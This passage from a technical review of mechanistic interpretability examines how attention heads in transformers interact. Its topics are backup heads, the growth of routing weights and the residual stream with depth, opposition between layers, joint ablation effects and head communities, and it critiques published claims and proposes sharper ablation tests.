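The two methods give the same sign and the same order of heads. In both, heads 10.1 and 10.10 hardly respond, even though Wang and colleagues classed them as backups. But the change is 1.7 times the slope for head 10.7, 3.1 times for head 10.2 and 4.7 times for head 11.2. If one shared dose and a fixed slope for each head fully explained the changes, this multiple would be the same for every head. The comparison is loose, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues used different corrupted sentences and also ablated name mover 10.0. Still, it is consistent with some backup heads responding more strongly to a complete loss than their slopes near the normal run would suggest.

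Head 10.2 contributes slightly to the right answer in the normal run, so it does not oppose that answer as head 10.7 does. Its negative slope means only that it would contribute more if the name movers contributed less, as expected of a backup head.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose the iterative inference hypothesis, which predicts such spares. It holds that many heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it also removes the signal that the job still needs doing. In support of this, the backup name movers began to copy names when given the version of the residual stream that the name movers read. Rushing and Nanda also found that adding some heads' own output to their input shrinks those heads' direct effect. As evidence against the hypothesis, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have spares.

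A head that contributes in proportion to how much of the task remains would have a negative slope and follow the dose law exactly. The straight lines are therefore compatible with heads that respond gradually to a loss, but they count against an abrupt switch in the seven heads that follow the law, within the range of doses tested. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out components that have no influence in the normal run and become active only after an ablation.

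## How interaction strength changes with depth

Most of the heads whose sign researchers have established are in the last few layers of GPT-2 small, so one might expect heads in late layers to affect one another more strongly than heads in early layers do. Kerce and Fox report that routing weights grow with depth in the Dual-Stream model. Results for ordinary transformers are more mixed, partly because the residual stream itself grows from layer to layer.

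### The trend in the routing tables

Kerce and Fox's tables come from one model with six layers of six heads. Counting layers from zero, they describe three stages:

| Layers | Routing weights | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Fairly uniform, close to 1 | Heads share information broadly |
| 2 and 3 | Strong for some pairs, weaker for others | Specific pairs of heads connect |
| 4 and 5 | Largest, up to about 3.5 | Heads depend on specific partners |

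The rise from about 1 to about 3.5 describes only the largest weights. Each layer has 72 weights, and the largest can rise while the average falls. Suppose a head in an early layer reads all six channels with a weight of 1, and a head in a deep layer reads one channel with a weight of 3.5 and the others with a weight of zero. The average weight is then 1 in the early head but 0.58 in the deep one. Normalisation gives all channels about the same size, so if their contents are unrelated, the early head's values are $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, times the size of one channel. The deep head's values are 3.5 times the size of one channel, which makes them only 43% larger than the early head's.

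Kerce and Fox infer from the large weights that deep heads rely more on coordination with other heads. In the example, however, the early head takes five-sixths of its input from other channels, whereas the deep head may take all of its input from its own. Supporting the inference would require knowing how much of each layer's weight connects different channels, but Kerce and Fox give no figures for this. They also do not report a direct test, which would set the weights between different channels to zero in one layer at a time and compare the increases in loss.

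### A larger stream needs larger writes

Later weights may also be larger simply to keep up with the residual stream. Adding a write makes the stream longer unless the write points against it strongly enough, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains. Since each block normalises the stream before reading it, a write's effect depends on its size relative to everything else there. Suppose that the stream has a norm (its length as a vector) of 10 in an early layer and 35 in a late one, and that a head writes at right angles to it:

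| Norm of the stream | Norm of the write | Relative size | Change in the stream's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 5.7° |
| 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 1.6° |
| 35 | 3.5 | 10% | 5.7° |

In the late layer, a head's output has to be 3.5 times as large as in the earlier layer to turn the residual stream by the same angle. Routing weights could therefore grow from 1 to 3.5 without any change in how strongly heads influence one another.

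Kerce and Fox do not report the norm of their model's stream, but *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers a simple way to estimate such growth. The sum of $L$ independent contributions, each with a norm of 1, has a norm of about $\sqrt{L}$ because their squared norms add up. When attention begins in the last layer of a six-layer model, the stream contains the embedding and ten writes, so its norm would be about $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.3, times that of the embedding. This is close to the rise in the routing weights, but the match is only suggestive because real writes differ in size and are not independent. Also, in the token-factored mode, attention writes only to the token stream, which by then contains the embedding and five writes and would have grown 2.4-fold.

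This explanation fits the output weights better than the value weights, because the output table writes to the stream directly, while the value table reads normalised channels, whose size doesn't change as the stream grows. Kerce and Fox do not say which table contains the weight of 3.5. Even knowing the table would not show whether the explanation is right, because scale can move between a head's two sets of weights without changing the model. A path weight of 3.5 can be the product of a value weight of 1 and an output weight of 3.5, or of two weights of about 1.9. If both weights on a path were 3.5, the path weight would be 12.25, far more than a 3.5-fold growth of the stream requires.

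The explanation largely fails for the version in the companion paper's appendix, where the values come from the unnormalised token stream. These values grow with the stream, so the writes can grow as fast as the stream even if the weights stay the same.

According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in several language models. The norms of the attention and feed-forward output matrices grow at a similar rate, while those of the query, key and value matrices stay roughly constant.

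Part of the growth may be in the normalisation steps instead. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* argues that, because training penalises large weights, large outputs probably come from the learned gains that multiply each block's normalised input. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes how the size and direction of these gains change with depth, and interprets the pattern as a code for a layer's position. It replaces each layer's separate gains with one shared set, rotated and scaled by a few depth-dependent numbers. This improved the accuracy of image models by up to 0.9 percentage points, which suggests that a simple pattern is enough for the gains, but not that the network uses the pattern to keep track of depth.

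### Measures that survive rescaling

Path weights avoid the ambiguity between value and output weights, but they still depend on how scale is divided between the normalisation gains and the value weights. If the values have their own normalisation step, one can double channel 2's gains and shifts and halve every value weight that reads the channel. This halves all path weights from channel 2 without changing what the model computes. One therefore has to multiply the gains into the path weights before comparing layers.

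The scale of the whole stream is also arbitrary, because multiplying the embeddings and all writes by the same number barely changes each block's normalised input. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) reports that the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks keep growing in the later stages of training, and attributes this growth to drift along this symmetry. Because the drift multiplies all layers by the same factor, it affects comparisons of path weights between models or between checkpoints of one model, but not comparisons between layers of one model.

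Measuring writes relative to the stream avoids all three problems. If $w$ is what a head writes at some position and $x$ is the stream just before, the relative write size is $\lVert w \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$. Multiplying it by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors gives a signed measure:

$$s = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}\cos(w, x) = \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

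A write with $s = -0.1$ shortens the stream by a tenth along the stream's own direction. In the Dual-Stream model, $x$ should be a single channel, because the model normalises each channel separately. To measure how much of an earlier head's write a later head cancels, one can replace $x$ with the earlier head's write. A result of −1 then means the later head removes all of it.

These measures require running the model on text, so they lack the main convenience of a routing table. They also don't measure how later heads use a write. A small write in a direction that many later heads read can matter more than a large write in a direction that none of them read.

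### How large models use their later layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the size of each layer's write relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten mathematical word problems. The stream grew faster than the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The relative write size was fairly consistent in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, most steeply for attention, and grew again only in the last few layers.

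Later layers do not enlarge their outputs enough to keep up with the stream, so the relative size of those outputs falls. Csordás and colleagues suggest weight decay as one reason, since it discourages the large weights that later layers would need. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* points out that normalisation imposes another limit. A layer receives only a normalised stream, so it has no information about the stream's size at a particular token and can match that size only on average.

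Csordás and colleagues also tested how much layers depend on one another. They skipped one layer at a time and measured the relative change in what each later layer added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, though it affected the final prediction about as much. In another test, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half then had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the top.

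This is evidence against extending Kerce and Fox's inference to large models. Late layers in Llama seem mostly to refine the prediction for the current token, fairly independently of one another. But the low relative write size and the weak effect of skipping are not separate pieces of evidence, because a write that is small compared with the stream barely changes the normalised input of later layers, so removing it will usually have little effect on them. The measurements also cover whole layers, so they could miss strong interactions between a few heads. When Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's write from the input of each later layer separately, the effect was noticeably larger for some pairs of layers, which were not always close together.

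Comparing the two models requires a common scale of depth. In a separate experiment with Qwen models, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. If this also holds across different designs, layers 4 and 5 of the Dual-Stream model correspond to the last third of Llama, where relative writes are mostly small. The two trends do not directly conflict, because one measures the absolute size of weights and the other the relative size of writes. Measuring relative write size in the Dual-Stream model would show whether its deep heads differ from Llama's.

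### Coupling and distance

Composition scores, which depend only on weights, vary unevenly with depth in GPT-2 small. For each pair of layers, Wang subtracts the share of avoidant head pairs from the share of super-coupled ones, counting all three kinds of composition together. Heads in layers 2 to 6 tend to form super-coupled pairs with heads in the next one to three layers, while heads in layers 7 to 11 tend to form avoidant pairs with one another. Layer 0 is unusual because its heads form avoidant pairs with those in layers 1 to 7 but super-coupled pairs with those in layers 10 and 11.

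Layer totals can hide important exceptions. For example, the inhibition heads and name movers of the IOI task are all in layers 7 to 10, where heads tend to avoid one another, yet their interaction is one of the best documented between heads.

Wang's 1,051 exceptionally strong links span a median of five layers, compared with four for all eligible pairs, and the share of pairs with such a link roughly doubles with distance. This is compatible with the short-range coupling in layers 2 to 6 because Wang judges each link only against others of the same length. A link across eight layers can count as exceptional with a score that would be ordinary between neighbouring layers, so the higher share at long distances does not show that distant heads couple more strongly on average.

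Differences in the size of weight matrices complicate comparisons between layers. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the norms of OV and query-key matrices vary from layer to layer in GPT-2 small, and that V-composition scores tend to fall as the product of the two heads' norms rises. Rescaling the matrices would not remove this trend, because the score does not depend on a matrix's overall scale. Heads with larger norms must also differ in which directions they use or in the relative strength of those directions.

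Similarity between heads follows a different pattern. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well the queries, keys and values of other heads predict those of a given head. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the best predictor was usually in a different layer early in training, but in the same layer after 50,000 to 100,000 steps. Heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output, so this result is about similarity between heads rather than influence.

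### Opposition between adjacent layers

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for layers that cancel what earlier layers wrote. They computed the cosine between the total writes of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions. The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

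If two writes have the same norm, a cosine of −0.2 means the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The canceling component makes up only 4% of the later write's squared length, so most of what a layer writes does something other than cancel the earlier write.

To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the earlier layer's write by factors from 0 to 2 in the next layer's input. As the factor increased, the cosine between the two layers' writes became more negative, almost linearly. The next layer therefore acts as a counterweight, in the terms of Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments. When the factor was 0, the next layer wrote in the direction of the removed write, most strongly in early layers, which resembles self-repair.

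Patrawala and colleagues used a linear approximation of the next layer to examine how it changes the 50 directions that contributed most to the earlier write. Many of these directions fell into two groups, one that the layer cancelled almost completely and one that it strengthened by about half. They suggest that a layer proposes several features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

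The opposition also varies with the text. If every cosine below −0.1 counts as a correction, Llama 3.1 8B made an average of 12.4 corrections at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". The opposition also develops during training. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition after 5% of training, but by 21% opposition had begun to appear in the middle layers.

These results are weak evidence about opposition between heads. Attention blocks in different layers tended to write in similar directions. Feed-forward blocks did most of the cancelling, and opposed both the attention block and the feed-forward block before them. Individual heads could still cancel one another, since a block's total write doesn't show what each head writes. The pattern is also absent from GPT-2, where researchers have found most of the known negative heads, and from Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues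 suggest that dropout, which both families use, may be the reason.

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found a similar trend when they compared each layer's write with the whole stream rather than with the previous layer's write. The cosines were mostly positive in the earliest layers. Layers in the rest of the first half tended to erase what was in the stream, and around the middle the layers switched to strengthening it. By both measures, then, cancellation in Llama models is more typical of the earlier layers.

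Opposition between heads appears much later when it is measured by direct effects on the output. The negative name movers of GPT-2 small are in layers 10 and 11. In the 12-layer classifier that Bouger and colleagues studied, the strongest heads in both directions were also mostly in the last two layers, even though the score accounts for each head's share of the stream. When the classifier wrongly flagged a harmless prompt, the contributions towards "injection" rose abruptly near the end of the network. Direct effects are a less reliable guide to early heads, so both results can miss much of the cancellation in earlier layers.

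## Hubs, communities and compensation among heads

Some claims about attention heads concern whole groups. Kerce and Fox describe one head as a hub and suggest that heads correct one another's errors. Wang divides the heads of GPT-2 small into communities. Strong weights between pairs of heads are not enough to support such claims, because strongly connected heads can still contribute independently. If heads coordinate, the effect of removing several together should differ from the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

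Let $E(S)$ be the rise in the model's loss when one ablates the set of heads $S$. For two heads $A$ and $B$, the joint term is

$$J = E(A, B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

Invented numbers for three cases show what its sign means:

| Case | $E(A)$ | $E(B)$ | $E(A, B)$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heads do separate jobs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Either head can do the same job | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
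| Head $B$ only works with the output of $A$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that tests on single heads can fail to tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method first removes a primary set of components, then ranks the others by how much the effect of ablating each one has grown. On the IOI task, this recovered the known backup heads.

Two heads can have a nonzero $J$ without passing information between them. For example, two heads in the same layer that copy the same token can replace each other, although neither can receive the other's output. Showing that a connection matters requires cutting it while leaving both heads in place.

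$J$ also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the right one leads by 4 logits, with two heads contributing 2 each. The contributions add up, so $J$ is zero if one measures the lead. But removing one head raises the loss by 0.109 and removing both raises it by 0.675, so $J$ is 0.457 if one measures the loss. A confident model can lose part of its lead with little increase in loss, so heads that work independently can look like backups for each other.

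### Two hubs

Kerce and Fox call head 0 a hub in both the value and the output tables of their model. They say it receives strong inputs from several heads and sends its output to many others, and suggest that it might combine syntactic and semantic information. They infer this from the weights alone and do not report how the model behaves without head 0.

"Head 0" also refers to six different heads, one in each layer, which have their own queries and keys and share only channel 0. A busy head would have large weights in row 0 of a value table, which sets what the head reads, and in column 0 of the output table, which sets where it writes. A busy channel would have large weights in column 0 of the value table and row 0 of the output table. Kerce and Fox do not distinguish busy heads from busy channels. If the tables come from a model with a frozen token stream, a column of large weights in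 the value table means only that many heads use the same block of the token's embedding.

A head that reads every channel need not integrate what it reads. As long as its attention pattern stays the same, and leaving normalisation aside, its output is linear. If two earlier heads write $a$ and $b$, then

$$W_{OV}(a + b) = W_{OV}\,a + W_{OV}\,b$$

The head passes on the two signals separately, so the joint term for its output is zero. The signals can still interact if they change where the head attends, or later in normalisation or a feed-forward block, but a routing table doesn't describe any of these steps.

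Head 4.7 in GPT-2 small is a hub of this simple kind. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked heads by the projection-kernel scores they receive from earlier heads and send to later ones. Head 4.7 ranked first as a receiver through values and first as a sender to keys. The ranking does not correct for depth, so it favours late heads as receivers and early heads as senders. But head 4.7 has 48 heads in earlier layers and 84 in later ones, so its position alone does not explain why it came first in both.

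Yamagiwa and colleagues found from the head's attention that it is an identity head, meaning that each position attends almost entirely to itself, so the head moves hardly any information between tokens. Without normalisation, it changes the residual stream at each position from $x$ to roughly $(I + W_{OV})\,x$. This can strengthen or weaken what is already in the stream, or copy it into directions that other heads read more easily.

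Later heads can also read the original writes directly from the stream, and Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the head's contribution from these direct reads. They also found identity heads among the high-scoring heads in another model, BLOOM-560M. Measures of overlap may therefore give high scores to heads that read and write widely, whether or not the model depends on them to pass anything on.

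### Communities in the communication map

Wang provides stronger evidence because he tests a group of heads by removing it. He starts with the 1,051 exceptionally strong links in GPT-2 small and joins two heads if at least one of their three kinds of composition is on that list. He weights each pair by how many of the three kinds are on the list. This connects 133 of the 144 heads in a single network with 717 joined pairs.

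He then divides the network with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with a high modularity:

$$Q = \sum_{c} \left[\frac{w_c}{W} - \left(\frac{s_c}{2W}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the groups. $W$ is the total link weight in the network, $w_c$ is the total weight of the links inside group $c$, and $s_c$ is the sum of the link weights of all heads in the group, which counts each link inside the group twice. Modularity is therefore the share of link weight inside the groups minus the share expected by chance.

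The result was five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a modularity of 0.283. Modularity is the share of link weight that falls inside communities minus the share expected by chance. If link weight were proportional to community size, the chance share would be about 21%, so roughly half of the weight falls inside communities. The other half connects different communities, so they are far from separate. The communities are fairly stable, since nine of ten runs with different random seeds gave five communities and one gave six.

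One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's strongest induction heads and two of the three name movers. Wang chose it for ablation because the function of the induction heads is known. He gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The average loss was 12.61 on the first 128 tokens and 0.21 on the copy, and the difference measures how well the model copies from context. Wang used mean ablation on the community and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of 30 heads, each with the same number in each layer as the community.

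| Heads removed | Number | Copying lost | Median for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The joint effects are large, but their sign depends on how one divides the community. For head 4.11 and the other 24 heads, the joint term is 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5, or 57.5 percentage points. This suggests that several heads can supply what head 4.11 supplies, even though head 4.11 is the strongest K-composition writer to every induction head in the map. For the five induction heads and the remaining 25, the joint term is 94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9, or −39.0 points. The induction heads probably depend on what the other heads supply, so removing both groups does less damage than the sum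 of their separate effects. The two effects also could not add in full, because their sum would exceed 100%.

Wang interprets the results as redundancy, which fits the positive joint term. However, some of that term may come from using loss as the scale for copying. The model predicts the copied tokens very confidently, so it can lose some support for them before the loss rises much.

The random sets show that removing 30 heads does not by itself stop the model from copying. They don't show that the community's boundary matters, because Wang drew them from outside the community where possible, so they lack the heads already known to perform the task. A stricter control would remove head 4.11 together with 24 random heads from outside the community. If the model still copied well, the map would have identified the particular heads that can replace head 4.11.

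The ablation gave a similarly clear result in GPT-2 medium, where removing the community destroyed 93.4% of copying, compared with 2.0% for random sets. Removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed only 4.7%, so other heads can largely compensate for their loss. Results from other models are harder to interpret. In GPT-Neo, random sets of heads destroyed 63.5% or 97.1% of copying, depending on how Wang matched them. In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 of the 1,024 heads. Random sets of the same size from outside it destroyed only 2.9% of copying. Sets matched by layer destroyed 90.5%, but they had to include 222 of the community's own heads. Wang did not ablate the communities with other functions.

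Heads can also depend on a common signal without influencing one another. In a separate experiment, Wang looked for directions that heads throughout the model read and write, and chose the two that carried the most positional information relative to token information. Deleting these two from GPT-2 small's residual stream in every layer reduced copying by 92.3%, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. Deleting the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, so the damage was not limited to copying. Heads that rely on such directions would tend to have high composition scores with one another, so this shared use could explain part of a community's structure.

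### The attention-sharpening test

Kerce and Fox base their claim about compensation on a test that makes attention more selective. They multiply the scores of every head by a factor $\alpha$ before the softmax, without retraining the model:

$$A_\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\alpha\,\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, a head normally gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With $\alpha = 16$, the first token gets practically all the attention. Kerce and Fox tested four models with frozen token streams. One of these models had dense mixing and a gate that scales each head's output.

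| Mixing in attention | Loss at $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = 16$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Dense | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 27% |
| Dense with gate | 1.88 | 2.15 | 2.39 | 27% |

Kerce and Fox argue that the Kronecker model loses least because its routing weights let heads compensate for one another. If head 3 selects the wrong token, heads 0 and 4 receive its output and can route around the error. They say heads have no such mechanism with independent mixing.

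The results for the dense models count against this explanation. Dense mixing can do everything that Kronecker mixing can, but the gated dense model lost as much as the model with independent mixing. Communication between heads is therefore not enough to protect a model. The advantage over the ordinary dense model is also small, with a difference in loss of 0.02 at $\alpha = 16$, and Kerce and Fox report no repeated runs.

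They also report areas under the loss curves of 97.2 for the Kronecker model and 99.8 for the dense one, but their published losses do not reproduce this difference. Joining each model's five points with straight lines gives areas of 30.9 and 30.8, which are practically equal.

The proposed mechanism does not fit the architecture either. Heads 0, 3 and 4 are in the same layer and compute their attention patterns in parallel, so only heads in later layers could respond to an error in head 3. With a frozen token stream, those later heads cannot receive head 3's output through their values. They could receive it through their queries and keys, but these use dense matrices in all four models.

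A simpler explanation is that the models differ in how selective their attention is to begin with. A head that already gives one token 95% of its attention changes little when its scores are multiplied by 16, while a head that divides its attention between several tokens can change a lot. Kerce and Fox do not compare the initial selectivity of the four models.

Sharpening all heads at once is also a poor way to detect compensation, because it disturbs the heads that would compensate. One could instead sharpen each head separately, add up the increases in loss, and compare the sum with the increase from sharpening all heads together. If heads normally compensate for one another, the separate increases should be small and their sum should be well below the joint increase.

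### What guides a coreference head

No single routing table can support Kerce and Fox's claim that earlier syntactic heads feed later coreference heads, because each table covers only one layer. Multiplying the tables of two layers would show how much of an earlier head's output enters a later head's values, but not how the later head finds the right word.

Kerce and Fox identify coreference heads by where they attend, which depends on queries and keys, not on the value table. A syntactic head could therefore guide a coreference head's attention even if none of the syntactic head's output entered the coreference head's values. A strong link through values could also leave unchanged which word the coreference head attends to.

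Supporting the claim would first require identifying syntactic heads in the Kronecker model by their behaviour, which Kerce and Fox do not report doing. One could then remove these heads' output from only the coreference head's queries and keys, and check whether the coreference head still attends to the right word. Removing their output from only its values would show whether the information it receives through them matters for the final prediction.

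### Whether the head is the right unit

All these tests treat the head as the basic unit, but a single function can extend over several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a language model into smaller pieces without assuming that each piece belongs to one head. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices,

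$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where each piece reads a single direction $v_c$ and writes a single direction $u_c$. They train the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. It must still work when one removes the others in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

In the attention layers, most pieces spanned several heads. A layer's full query matrix produces the queries of all its heads, so one piece can respond to a single direction in the stream and change several heads' queries together. Bushnaq and colleagues found that attention to the previous token is distributed across heads in this way. The parts of the value and output matrices involved use non-overlapping subspaces, which suggests that several heads attend to the previous token but move different information from it.

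*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* supports a similar conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, five other heads were enough to predict a head's keys with an average $R^2$ of 0.76, so they accounted for 76% of the variation on average. In OLMo-2, the key subspaces of heads in the same layer increasingly overlapped during training, while their value subspaces stayed nearly perpendicular. Heads in the same layer thus seem to share much of what determines where they attend, but less of the information they move.

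Removing head 4.11 hardly affects copying in GPT-2 small, possibly because other heads also carry information about the previous token. Removing one of these heads would then leave most of the function in place, and only removing them together would show how much the model depends on it. These heads would have a large joint term even if they exchanged no information, because they perform parts of the same function.

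The head is not an arbitrary unit, however, because the softmax works on each head separately. A piece that spans several heads therefore still acts through several attention patterns. The training method also rewards descriptions that use few pieces on each input, which may favour pieces that combine similar parts of different heads. Bushnaq and colleagues studied one small model, so their result does not show how common such functions are in larger ones.

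### Removing routing weights singly and jointly

The Kronecker model allows a more direct test of coordination than ordinary transformers do, because one can cut the route between two channels by setting a single number to zero. The arbitrary sign and scale of a routing weight do not matter here, since zero stays zero however one rescales the head. The test needs a token-factored model, in which later heads can read earlier heads' output through their values:

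1. Set one weight between different channels to zero and measure how much the right token's lead over its strongest rival falls.
2. Do the same for pairs of weights, and calculate $J$ with the fall in the lead in place of the rise in loss.
3. Remove larger groups, such as all the weights that connect head 0 of one layer with other channels.
4. Compare the results with those for random groups of weights that have similar sizes and come from the same layers.

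A model with six layers of six heads has 360 weights between different channels, which form 64,620 pairs, few enough to test them all. For groups of more than two weights, one could follow *Conditional Co-Ablation* and look for weights that become more important after others are removed. It would also be worth replacing what a route carries with its average instead of zero, because setting it to zero changes the size of the channel and therefore its normalisation.

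Some joint effects follow from the model's design alone. A value weight and an output weight on the same path through a head multiply each other, so removing either one cuts the path, and removing both does no further damage to it. Their joint term will be negative whenever the path matters. Pairs on different paths are more informative, because a positive term would suggest that the model can use either route for the same information, and a term near zero would mean that the routes contribute independently.

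The same intervention would test the explanation of the sharpening results. Let $L_\alpha$ be the loss of the intact model at a given value of $\alpha$, and $L_\alpha^{\text{cut}}$ the loss without any weights between different channels. If these weights help heads compensate for poor selections, then

$$L_{16}^{\text{cut}} - L_{16} \;>\; L_1^{\text{cut}} - L_1$$

If the routes protect the model against sharpening, cutting them should do more damage when attention is sharp than when it is normal. If the damage is about the same in both cases, the routes are useful in general but do not protect against sharpening.
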